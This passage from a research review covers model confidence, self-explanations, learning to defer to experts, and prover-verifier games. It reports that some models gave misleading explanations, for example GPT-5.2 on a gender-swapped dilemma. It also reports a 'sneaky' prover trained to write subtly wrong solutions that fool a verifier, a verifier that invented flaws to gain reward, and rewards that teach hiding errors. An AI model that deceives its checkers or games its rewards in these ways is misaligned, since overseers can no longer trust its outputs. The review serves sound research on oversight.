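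In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' usual explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about likely errors that people could not get from the explanations.

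The other 179 participants read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which it did, and found that people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and with such a model people might learn to rely on the wording more.

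The matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects well. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who know that an answer is doubtful may still not know a better one, and Stringham and colleagues made the same argument about teaching people a model's errors. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

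### Explanations as predictions

A model's explanation of one answer, unlike its confidence in that answer, might help an observer predict the next, if it reveals a rule that the model also applies to other questions. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures it by *generality*, which is how widely an observer can apply the explanation to new questions, and *precision*, which is how well the resulting predictions match the model's answers.

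*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an imprecise explanation. A model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, but then answers that penguins can't. An observer relying on the explanation would expect it to answer that penguins can fly. The model's answers about both birds are correct, so predicting its answers is different from predicting its errors. To foresee an error, the observer would also need to know the right answer to the new question.

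To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have the observer predict the model's answer both with and without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it provides 30% of the possible improvement. The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in at most two respects. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. The explanations provided 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, depending on the model that wrote them. They helped most with diabetes diagnoses and least with moral dilemmas.

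Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

People seem to benefit less than language models from a model's explanations of its own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In a larger version of the test with language models as the predictors, accuracy rose by about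 15 or 30 points, depending on which model made the predictions. The volunteers' written reasons suggest that they predicted best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

### Training for better explanations

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on artificial examples whose explanations agreed with one another. Consistency rose by 10% relative to its starting level on the four datasets used for training, and by 4.5% on seven others.

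Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write reasoning that helps an observer predict its answers. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and run the model with and without the hint. A second model reads the reasoning from the run with the hint and predicts the first model's answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to disclose whether the hint affected its answer, trying up to ten times until the observer predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

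On one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer caught only 12% of the cases in which a hint changed gpt-oss-120b's answer before training. After training, the observer caught 87% and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model writes that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "Yes", but will adjust its answer to the user's view.

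The model still gives in to the user, but a reader can now see that it does. BCT had the opposite effect in Imran and colleagues' tests: hints influenced the model less, but their influence became harder to notice. Hase and Potts's training usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and they expect that rewarding right answers would recover the loss.

The gains were mostly limited to hints that favored an answer. For hints against an answer, the score for detecting their influence rose only from 53% to 57%. For ordinary related questions, the observer's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On some datasets, it rose because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative.

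In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected more varied training data. An AI agent looked for odd behavior in a model's replies to real prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30.

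They used such experiments to train two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. Both improved, even on types of prompt not in the training data, and predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. Models trained to write free-form explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their explanations often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong.

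### Can an observer trust a self-report?

A self-report comes from the same system whose reliability is in doubt. If a model misreads a question, the misreading may make it confident in a wrong answer. An observer can still test self-reports by comparing the model's stated confidence with its results. If answers given with 90% confidence turn out to be right 70% of the time, the observer can treat a stated 90% as 70%.

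This check needs questions with verifiable answers, and its results may not carry over to different questions. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other datasets, so a user who had checked the model only on HotpotQA would trust its figures too much elsewhere. Explanations are harder to check because the observer first has to turn them into predictions.

Another model may be able to make the same predictions. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations provided 1.7 to 4.3 points more of the possible improvement than explanations from other model families, which they attribute to self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two models on data about themselves and each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other could predict itself.

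The results may differ because the outside model had to explain a single answer in the first study, but learned from many experiments on the model it was predicting in the second. If that is why the advantage disappeared, an observer who distrusts a model's self-reports could train a different model on the same experiments and look for cases where the two models' predictions disagree.

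## Learning to defer: training the model and the hand-over together

When a model reports low confidence, the user still has to decide what to do with the answer. *Deferral* automates that decision by passing the input to another specific decision-maker, such as a human expert or a larger model. Chow's rule assigns the same value to abstaining on every input, but the value of deferring depends on how likely that decision-maker is to be right about the input.

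Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays has a 70% chance of being right about each of two patients. A radiologist has a 90% chance with the first patient and a 60% chance with the second. The model should hand over the first patient and keep the second, even though it is equally confident about both. The radiologist may do better on the first because of information the model doesn't have, such as the patient's history.

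### The system loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier, and a *router* that decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. (Most papers call it a rejector.) Let h(x) be the classifier's answer, m the expert's answer and y the right one, and let r(x) be 1 if the router hands the input over and 0 if it doesn't. The system loss is the average of

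[h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0] + [m ≠ y and r(x) = 1]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. This is simply the team's error rate. It is lowest when the classifier always gives the most probable label and the router hands over whenever the expert is more likely to be right than that label. To learn this, the developer needs examples that include the expert's own answer as well as the right one.

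A count of errors has no useful gradient, so developers train on a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as an extra class. The network has one output for each label and one for "defer", scaled so that they add up to 1. If p_y is the output for the right label, the loss is

−log p_y − [m = y] log p_defer

The second term rewards deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right.

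Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the network's outputs are 30% for "pneumonia", 50% for "healthy" and 20% for "defer". If the radiologist correctly said pneumonia, the loss is −ln 0.3 − ln 0.2 = 2.81. A training step lowers the score for "healthy" and raises the other two, raising "defer" slightly more. If the radiologist was wrong, the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and the step raises the score for "pneumonia" and lowers the other two.

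Over many patients, these pushes balance out. If 70% of the patients who look like this one have pneumonia, and the radiologist is right about 90% of them, the loss is lowest when the three outputs are in the proportion 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.9. That gives "defer" 47% and "pneumonia" 37%, so the network defers to the radiologist. If the radiologist is right about only 60%, "pneumonia" gets 44% and "defer" 38%, so the network makes the diagnosis itself.

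### Two guarantees

Researchers want two guarantees from a surrogate. *Bayes consistency* means that minimising the surrogate would also minimise the system loss if training could choose among all possible functions. Real models can't represent every function, so *realizable consistency* concerns the type of model in use. It means that if some classifier and router of that type would together make no errors, minimising the surrogate will find such a pair.

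Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, show that the 2020 surrogate has only the first guarantee. The trouble comes from the examples that the expert gets right. On these, the loss is lowest when the network splits its output equally between the right label and "defer". A network that puts 99% on "defer" and 0.5% on the right label has a loss of 5.3, although handing over is a perfectly good choice. A model of limited capacity therefore spends some of it on cases that the expert would handle anyway. Their replacement is

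−2 log(p_y + [m = y] p_defer)

which gives the same network a loss of 0.01. On artificial data for which a perfect linear classifier and router existed, teams trained with the new loss were right 97.9% of the time, against 89.1% with the old one.

Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss was also Bayes consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, settled the question by rewriting the system loss before smoothing it. Let c be 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right. The loss on one input is then

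c · [output is not y] + (1 − c) · [output is neither y nor "defer"]

They replace each bracket with a decreasing function Ψ of the probability that the network puts on acceptable outputs:

c · Ψ(p_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(p_y + p_defer)

The correct label is always acceptable, and deferring is acceptable only when the expert is right. When Ψ is the negative logarithm, this loss is half the 2023 loss, so the 2023 loss already had both guarantees. When Ψ(t) = 1 − t, both guarantees also hold if the expert charges a fee.

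These guarantees have made little difference on real data so far. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on three datasets, and on each dataset the team accuracies were within 0.9 percentage points of one another. The guarantees also describe the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. Mozannar and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no fast algorithm can always find a linear pair that does better than guessing.

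### What the model alone loses

The alternative to joint training is *two-stage training*. The developer first trains the classifier for accuracy alone, then trains a router without changing the classifier. This preserves the model's capability, but the model can't adapt to the expert.

Suppose half of all tasks are type A, which the expert gets right 95% of the time, and half are type B, which the expert gets right 60% of the time. A model trained for accuracy gets 80% of each type right. If joint training lets the model do worse on type A, it might get 50% of type A and 90% of type B right. In both cases the router sends type A to the expert.

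| Training | Model on type A | Model on type B | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 80% | 80% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Joint | 50% | 90% | 70% | 92.5% |

Joint training lowers the model's own score by 10 points and raises the team's by 5. If the model has to answer everything when the expert is away, joint training raises the average score only if the expert is available more than two-thirds of the time.

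Mozannar and Sontag found a similar effect in 200 artificial datasets, each with two groups of cases and an expert who did well on one of them. When their loss gave the classifier no credit for fitting cases that the expert got right, the classifier and expert together were 6.4 points more accurate than with two-stage training. With half or full credit, they did no better than with two-stage training.

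The benefit mostly disappears with real experts. The table shows some of the team accuracies that Mozannar and colleagues measured for two methods. One trains with the 2023 loss, in most cases mixed with an ordinary classification loss. The other is a two-stage method that compares the classifier's confidence with the estimated chance that the expert is right.

| Task | Expert | Two-stage | Joint |
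|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with a perfect linear solution | Simulated | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| Photographs in ten classes | Simulated: perfect on five classes, guesses on the rest | 62.1% | 79.5% |
| Photographs in ten classes, with a stronger classifier | Human | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | Human | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Reoffending | Human | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Airspace opacity in chest X-rays | Human | 90.5% | 91.3% |

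Across the nine tasks with human answers, joint training changed the team's accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.2 points, with an average of +0.3. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the two-stage method first. The team figures don't measure how much accuracy the classifiers lost on their own, but the researchers warn that a classifier trained with their loss may make many errors on the cases it hands over, and that those cases may make up much of the data. Mixing in the ordinary loss counteracts this but gives up the guarantee of realizable consistency.

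*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proves that the possible advantage of joint training shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the router. This is a reason to expect small gains with large models, because a model that can learn both type A and type B does not have to sacrifice accuracy on either. For such a model, two-stage training works nearly as well as joint training and keeps the model's full capability.

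Deferral also uses the expert's time. In another experiment with photographs, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical human annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. Their jointly trained system was right on 96.3% of images, against 95.1% for the two-stage system, but it more than doubled the human's work by handing over 48% of the images instead of 21%. The jointly trained classifier was right on 99.2% of the images it kept, against 96.1% for the two-stage classifier.

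A developer can discourage hand-overs by adding a penalty for each one, so that the router defers only if the expert is better by at least that margin. But *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains that with the earlier surrogates, a penalty also makes the classifier worse at its own task. The penalty adds a term that flattens the network's outputs across labels, which makes the classifier more likely to choose the wrong label. This loss of capability doesn't help the team, and later surrogates try to remove it.

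Recent work extends deferral to several experts. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) obtain both guarantees for joint training and, under some further assumptions, for two-stage training, where the finished model is one of the experts the router can choose. Adding experts can weaken the classifier. If the 2020 loss has a "defer" output for each of ten experts, all of them right 90% of the time, a label with a 70% probability gets only 7% of the total output. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) avoids this by no longer making labels and experts share the same total. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a router that also decides which information to obtain for the chosen expert, such as a set of retrieved documents. An expert who does worse unaided can then be the best choice if easily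 obtained information would correct that expert's mistakes.

### When the person decides whether to accept

In all these systems, software decides who answers. Bansal and colleagues train for a different arrangement, in which the model always makes a recommendation and a person either accepts it or redoes the task. Accepting a right answer earns 1 and accepting a wrong one costs β. Redoing the task costs λ in effort, and the person then gets it right with probability a. A person who trusts the model's stated confidence and wants the highest average payoff should accept if that confidence is at least

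a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main experiments, the person is always right (a = 1), β is 1 and λ is 0.5, so the threshold is 75%. If p is the probability that the model gives to the right label, training maximises the average of

2p − 1 if the model's confidence is at least 75%, and 0.5 otherwise

The team scores 0.8 when the model is 90% confident in the right label and −0.8 when it is 90% confident in the wrong one. Below the confidence threshold, the person redoes the task and the team always scores 0.5, so the model can be less accurate on those cases without lowering the team's score.

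The researchers tried this with logistic regression and a small neural network on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. It worked best on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, where the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3% while the payoff from the team's actual decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

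On the real datasets, the expected payoff changed by between −0.027 and +0.066. For credit risk and reoffending it rose to 0.500, which is what the person would earn by redoing every task. The credit-risk model had learned to be uncertain about everything, so the team's payoff rose because the person stopped using the model, and the lost accuracy brought no other benefit. On hospital deaths, the retrained models made more predictions above the threshold. The gain there was larger when the person was less reliable. For the linear classifier, it was 0.127 if the person was right 80% of the time and 0.066 if the person was always right.

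Bansal and colleagues explain that the payoff is flat below the threshold, so its gradient there is zero. A new network is uncertain about nearly every input and so has nothing to learn from, which meant the researchers had to start from a classifier already trained for accuracy.

The second and more serious difficulty is that the payoff from actual decisions fell with both types of model on all four real datasets, not only with the linear classifiers for hospital deaths and credit risk. To check whether this happened only because training had got stuck, the researchers reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. The expected payoff rose on all six datasets, but the actual payoff still fell on five. Even searching directly for the highest actual payoff never raised it by as much as 0.01 on new data from the real datasets, and lowered it on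 two of them.

### How people do on the cases they receive

The system loss relies on records of how experts answered when no machine was involved. People may answer differently once they know that a model has passed a case to them.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The task is to say whether a photograph contains an animal, and most don't. Their router hands over about 1% of the photographs to people, which would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to 3 at most. They showed 198 people 80 of the photographs it had handed over, chosen so that the model had classified about half of them correctly.

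Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they learned only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they learned nothing about the model. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder on photographs they knew to be difficult. Seeing the model's prediction made participants less accurate overall. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants who saw its prediction but not its decision to defer were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

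People were also less accurate on the photographs that the model got wrong. Without seeing its predictions, they were correct on 66.3% of the photographs it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. A developer who relies on people's average accuracy across all the photographs will therefore overestimate how many of the model's errors people correct.

In one medical study, deferring changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI tool scored each condition. For some clinicians, the tool hid all its wrong scores, along with a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions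 whose scores the tool would hide.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatment missed | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's mostly wrong scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the scores removed the increase in unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatment as often as when they saw the wrong scores. Some may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool, the rate of missed needed treatment was 13 points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also differed in age and training.

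The researchers chose which scores to hide by looking at the correct diagnoses, so this was close to a perfect router. A real one would hide more right scores and show some wrong ones. It could also make bad hand-overs because it learned from people working alone. Suppose a model is right 58% of the time on some type of case. A router trained on the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 62% would hand these cases over, but if the hand-over itself lowers that accuracy to 55%, it should keep them. (The drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatment was statistically significant.)

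A person's accuracy can also depend on which cases they receive and how many. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) points out that a router trained on unbalanced data may hand over mostly one class, and its user study found that an unbalanced set of cases can make people less accurate on the more common class. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating human accuracy as constant, when people learn from practice and tire over a long session. A system that defers half its cases may therefore get worse answers from its expert than the records predict.

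### What a hand-over tells people

A hand-over is a timely warning because it comes before anyone acts on the model's answer, but it doesn't mean the model would have failed. The router compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's, so it will hand over a case on which the model is 95% reliable if the expert is 99% reliable. Someone who took every hand-over as a sign of weakness would underestimate the model wherever the expert is especially good. Treating hand-overs as signs of weakness is more accurate with joint training, because the model may have become worse at the cases it defers.

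Like an abstention, a hand-over gives people no rule for predicting the next one. Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues measured whether participants could tell in advance which cases the model would defer. With a linear router, a person could at least see how much weight each feature gets. Mozannar and colleagues' method finds the linear classifier and router with the fewest errors on the training data. On noisy artificial data where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, it reached 11.2% after 1,000 examples, compared with 17.8% for their smooth loss. But the search becomes slow on large datasets, and the resulting rule describes where the expert does better, which is not the same as where the model makes errors.

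An observer who knows what errors the model and the expert each make may still not foresee the errors they make as a team. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a hate-speech system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets. When a two-stage router divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points.

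## Prover-verifier games: making errors visible in the solution

A model can warn an observer that it may be wrong by abstaining, stating low confidence or handing over the task. Without such a warning, the observer has to find the mistake in the solution itself, so some developers train models to write solutions whose mistakes are easy to find. Their main method is the *prover-verifier game*, in which a model called the prover writes solutions and a weaker model, the verifier, tries to tell which are correct.

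*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) introduced the game. The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how a weak but trusted computer can check claims from a powerful but untrusted one. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the prover sends it a message that argues for "yes" whatever the right answer is. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is "yes", and *sound* if no prover can ever convince it when the right answer is "no".

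In one example, the question is whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the position of the plus sign, and the verifier learns to look there. If the picture has no plus sign, the prover sends the position of whatever looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it.

Anil and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can use any informative message against it, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover. But if the verifier commits first, without knowing the question, every stable outcome is complete and sound. They also found that verifiers trained with a prover that always helps are easy to deceive.

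When the prover writes full solutions, completeness means the verifier accepts the correct ones, and soundness means it rejects the wrong ones. Real verifiers only approximate these properties. Suppose a prover solves 80 of 100 problems, and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 76 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones, so an accepted solution has a 97% chance of being correct. If the prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, that chance falls to 86%.

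### One round of training

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the game to language models at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers, giving half of the problems to the prover and half to the verifier. Their method, *checkability training*, runs in rounds, each with two phases.

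The verifier trains first. It gives each solution a score V, and training compares a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. The software adjusts the verifier to increase

log σ(V of the right solution − V of the wrong one)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the gap into a probability. A gap of 2, for example, means that the verifier gives the right solution an 88% chance of being the right one. Nobody has to mark the individual mistakes, because the software checks only the final answers.

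The prover then trains by reinforcement learning. One model plays two roles, assigned by the prompt. In the *helpful* role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role it should write incorrect solutions that also convince it. The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score for the model's attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1.

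| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

At the end of the round, the researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data. They then discard both trained models and restart from the original ones. Each new verifier therefore learns from the tricks of all earlier provers, and each new prover has to find tricks that still work.

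### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover solely to give correct answers. It became highly accurate, but the solutions were largely unintelligible late in training. They also grew longer because the prover solved each problem in several ways.

They then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the various provers, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. About half of the solutions were wrong. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. People could reliably judge the original model's solutions. As the prover trained for correctness alone, they became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems it could not reliably solve, where an observer most needs to notice mistakes.

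With each round of checkability training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, until the solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone. The 20-point difference is the *legibility tax*, the accuracy lost by training for legible solutions instead of for correctness alone.

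Whether the loss in accuracy is worthwhile depends on how many errors the observer catches. In the assembly-line game, accepting a right answer earns 4 and accepting a wrong one loses 16, so someone who accepts every answer from an 80% accurate model earns nothing over 100 tasks. Suppose an observer of the 60% accurate model accepts 90% of its right answers. They earn 54 × 4 − 4 × 16 = 152 if they also accept 10% of its wrong answers, but only 24 if they accept 30%. An observer who could catch some of the 80% model's errors would also earn more than nothing from that model.

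The true tax may be smaller than 20 points. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. The helpful prover also shares its weights with the sneaky one, which may be why its accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The reward probably also adds to the tax. As the table shows, a helpful prover is penalized less for a wrong solution that is slightly convincing than for a right one that is unconvincing, so the reward favors abandoning answers it can't explain well.

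### How the sneaky prover exploits the verifier

In the first round, the sneaky prover's solutions had many obvious errors, such as 45 + 90 = 110. By later rounds, it had learned to write solutions that were sound except for one step. In one problem, two people split the cost of enough paint to cover 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution uses the right method, dividing and rounding up, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the two buy four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly from that mistake.

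Kirchner and colleagues report that people also found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to judge, but they warn that this result comes from a pilot study that may be flawed. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have tired or improved with practice. Fatigue alone could explain the fall in their accuracy, while practice would have hidden part of a real fall. The result for the helpful prover comes from the later study, in which the researchers assigned solutions at random.

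To test whether the verifiers had become sounder, the researchers trained new provers solely to deceive them, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these provers could, within 8,000 training steps, deceive verifiers that had a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three for several more rounds. These tests don't establish soundness in the strict sense, which would require the verifier to resist every possible prover.

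The verifier's size also affected training. Training worked much the same with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, it was unstable and produced weak provers that repeated phrases like "this means, this means". A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the provers' solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. But they had tuned their settings mainly for one size of verifier, so better settings might have helped the others.

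A verifier can also learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues tried another reward, which always ranked solutions that fitted the prover's role above those that didn't, however convincing they were. With this reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The verifier could do the same without checking any mathematics, and it didn't become steadily harder to fool. With the main reward, the classifier separated them almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last.

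### A separate solver and translator

Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover's work between two models. They first train a *solver* to answer correctly, then freeze it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier. The translator has two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, while the sneaky one has access to the right answer and has to argue for a different one.

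This requires changing the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues call a system complete if it always produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the correct solutions, since a model can write checkable solutions to some problems and still fail at others.

The solver and translator were Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. Both models are small and were already old in 2026. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

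| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But the translator's prompt included that answer and an instruction to end with it, so the accuracy figure would be the same even if the explanation were useless.

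The ordinary game may also be a weak baseline. Its prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low accuracy. Its accuracy was almost 35 points below the solver's, compared with a gap of 20 points in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and somewhat different training.

Kim and Lee did no human study, so their evidence for better legibility is a set of sample solutions, which generally became shorter and better structured. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same solution but gives the answer as 126.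 A reader can tell which answer is right only by doing the addition, a step that an earlier version of the faithful translation had included.

### When the solver is wrong

The solver gets 43% of the test problems wrong, and those are the problems where an observer most needs a legible solution. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so on those problems it has to write a proof for a wrong answer.

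Kim and Lee prove that, at an equilibrium of their game, the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. The reward in their proof always favors a more convincing translation, even when the solver is wrong. They note that both translators then try to make the verifier accept a wrong answer. This does no harm if the verifier is perfectly sound, because it rejects every wrong answer. With an imperfect verifier, or a person who reads the translation, this reward trains the model to hide its errors.

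In their experiments, Kim and Lee used a different reward. For each solver solution, the translator writes four proofs, and the software rescales their verifier scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A faithful proof with a score above 0 earns that score if the solver was right and loses it if the solver was wrong. This appears to discourage convincing proofs of wrong answers. But any proof with a score of 0 or less loses 2 points, whether or not the solver was right. Here are the rewards for four faithful proofs with different scores:

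| Verifier score after rescaling | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the proof with the highest reward is only slightly more convincing than average, but even the most convincing proof is penalized less than the two unconvincing ones. This holds for any set of four proofs, because a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7. In the example, the covariance between score and reward is 1.3 when the solver is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, so training pushes the translator towards more convincing proofs in both cases, though less strongly when the answer is wrong.

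The different strengths could still leave a gap that helps a verifier. Kim and Lee don't report how often their verifier rejected the faithful translator's wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors became easier to spot. A person might find them harder to spot, because the translator tidies a rough solution and may remove signs of confusion that would have made a reader suspicious.

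A developer could drop the 2-point penalty when the solver is wrong, so that convincing proofs of wrong answers earn the least. The translator would then have to learn to recognise the solver's mistakes, because its prompt doesn't include whether the solver was right. If it could do this, it might as well point the mistakes out.

### Rewarding a model for finding its own flaws

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for doing so. The model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is much larger than Kim and Lee's and writes full mathematical proofs. Its training uses a verifier but no sneaky prover. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or missing details, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier learned to predict these scores.

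At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether those flaws were real. With the checker's feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

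The prover writes a proof and then a critique that ends with a score for its own work. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the quality of the critique, the reward is

0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

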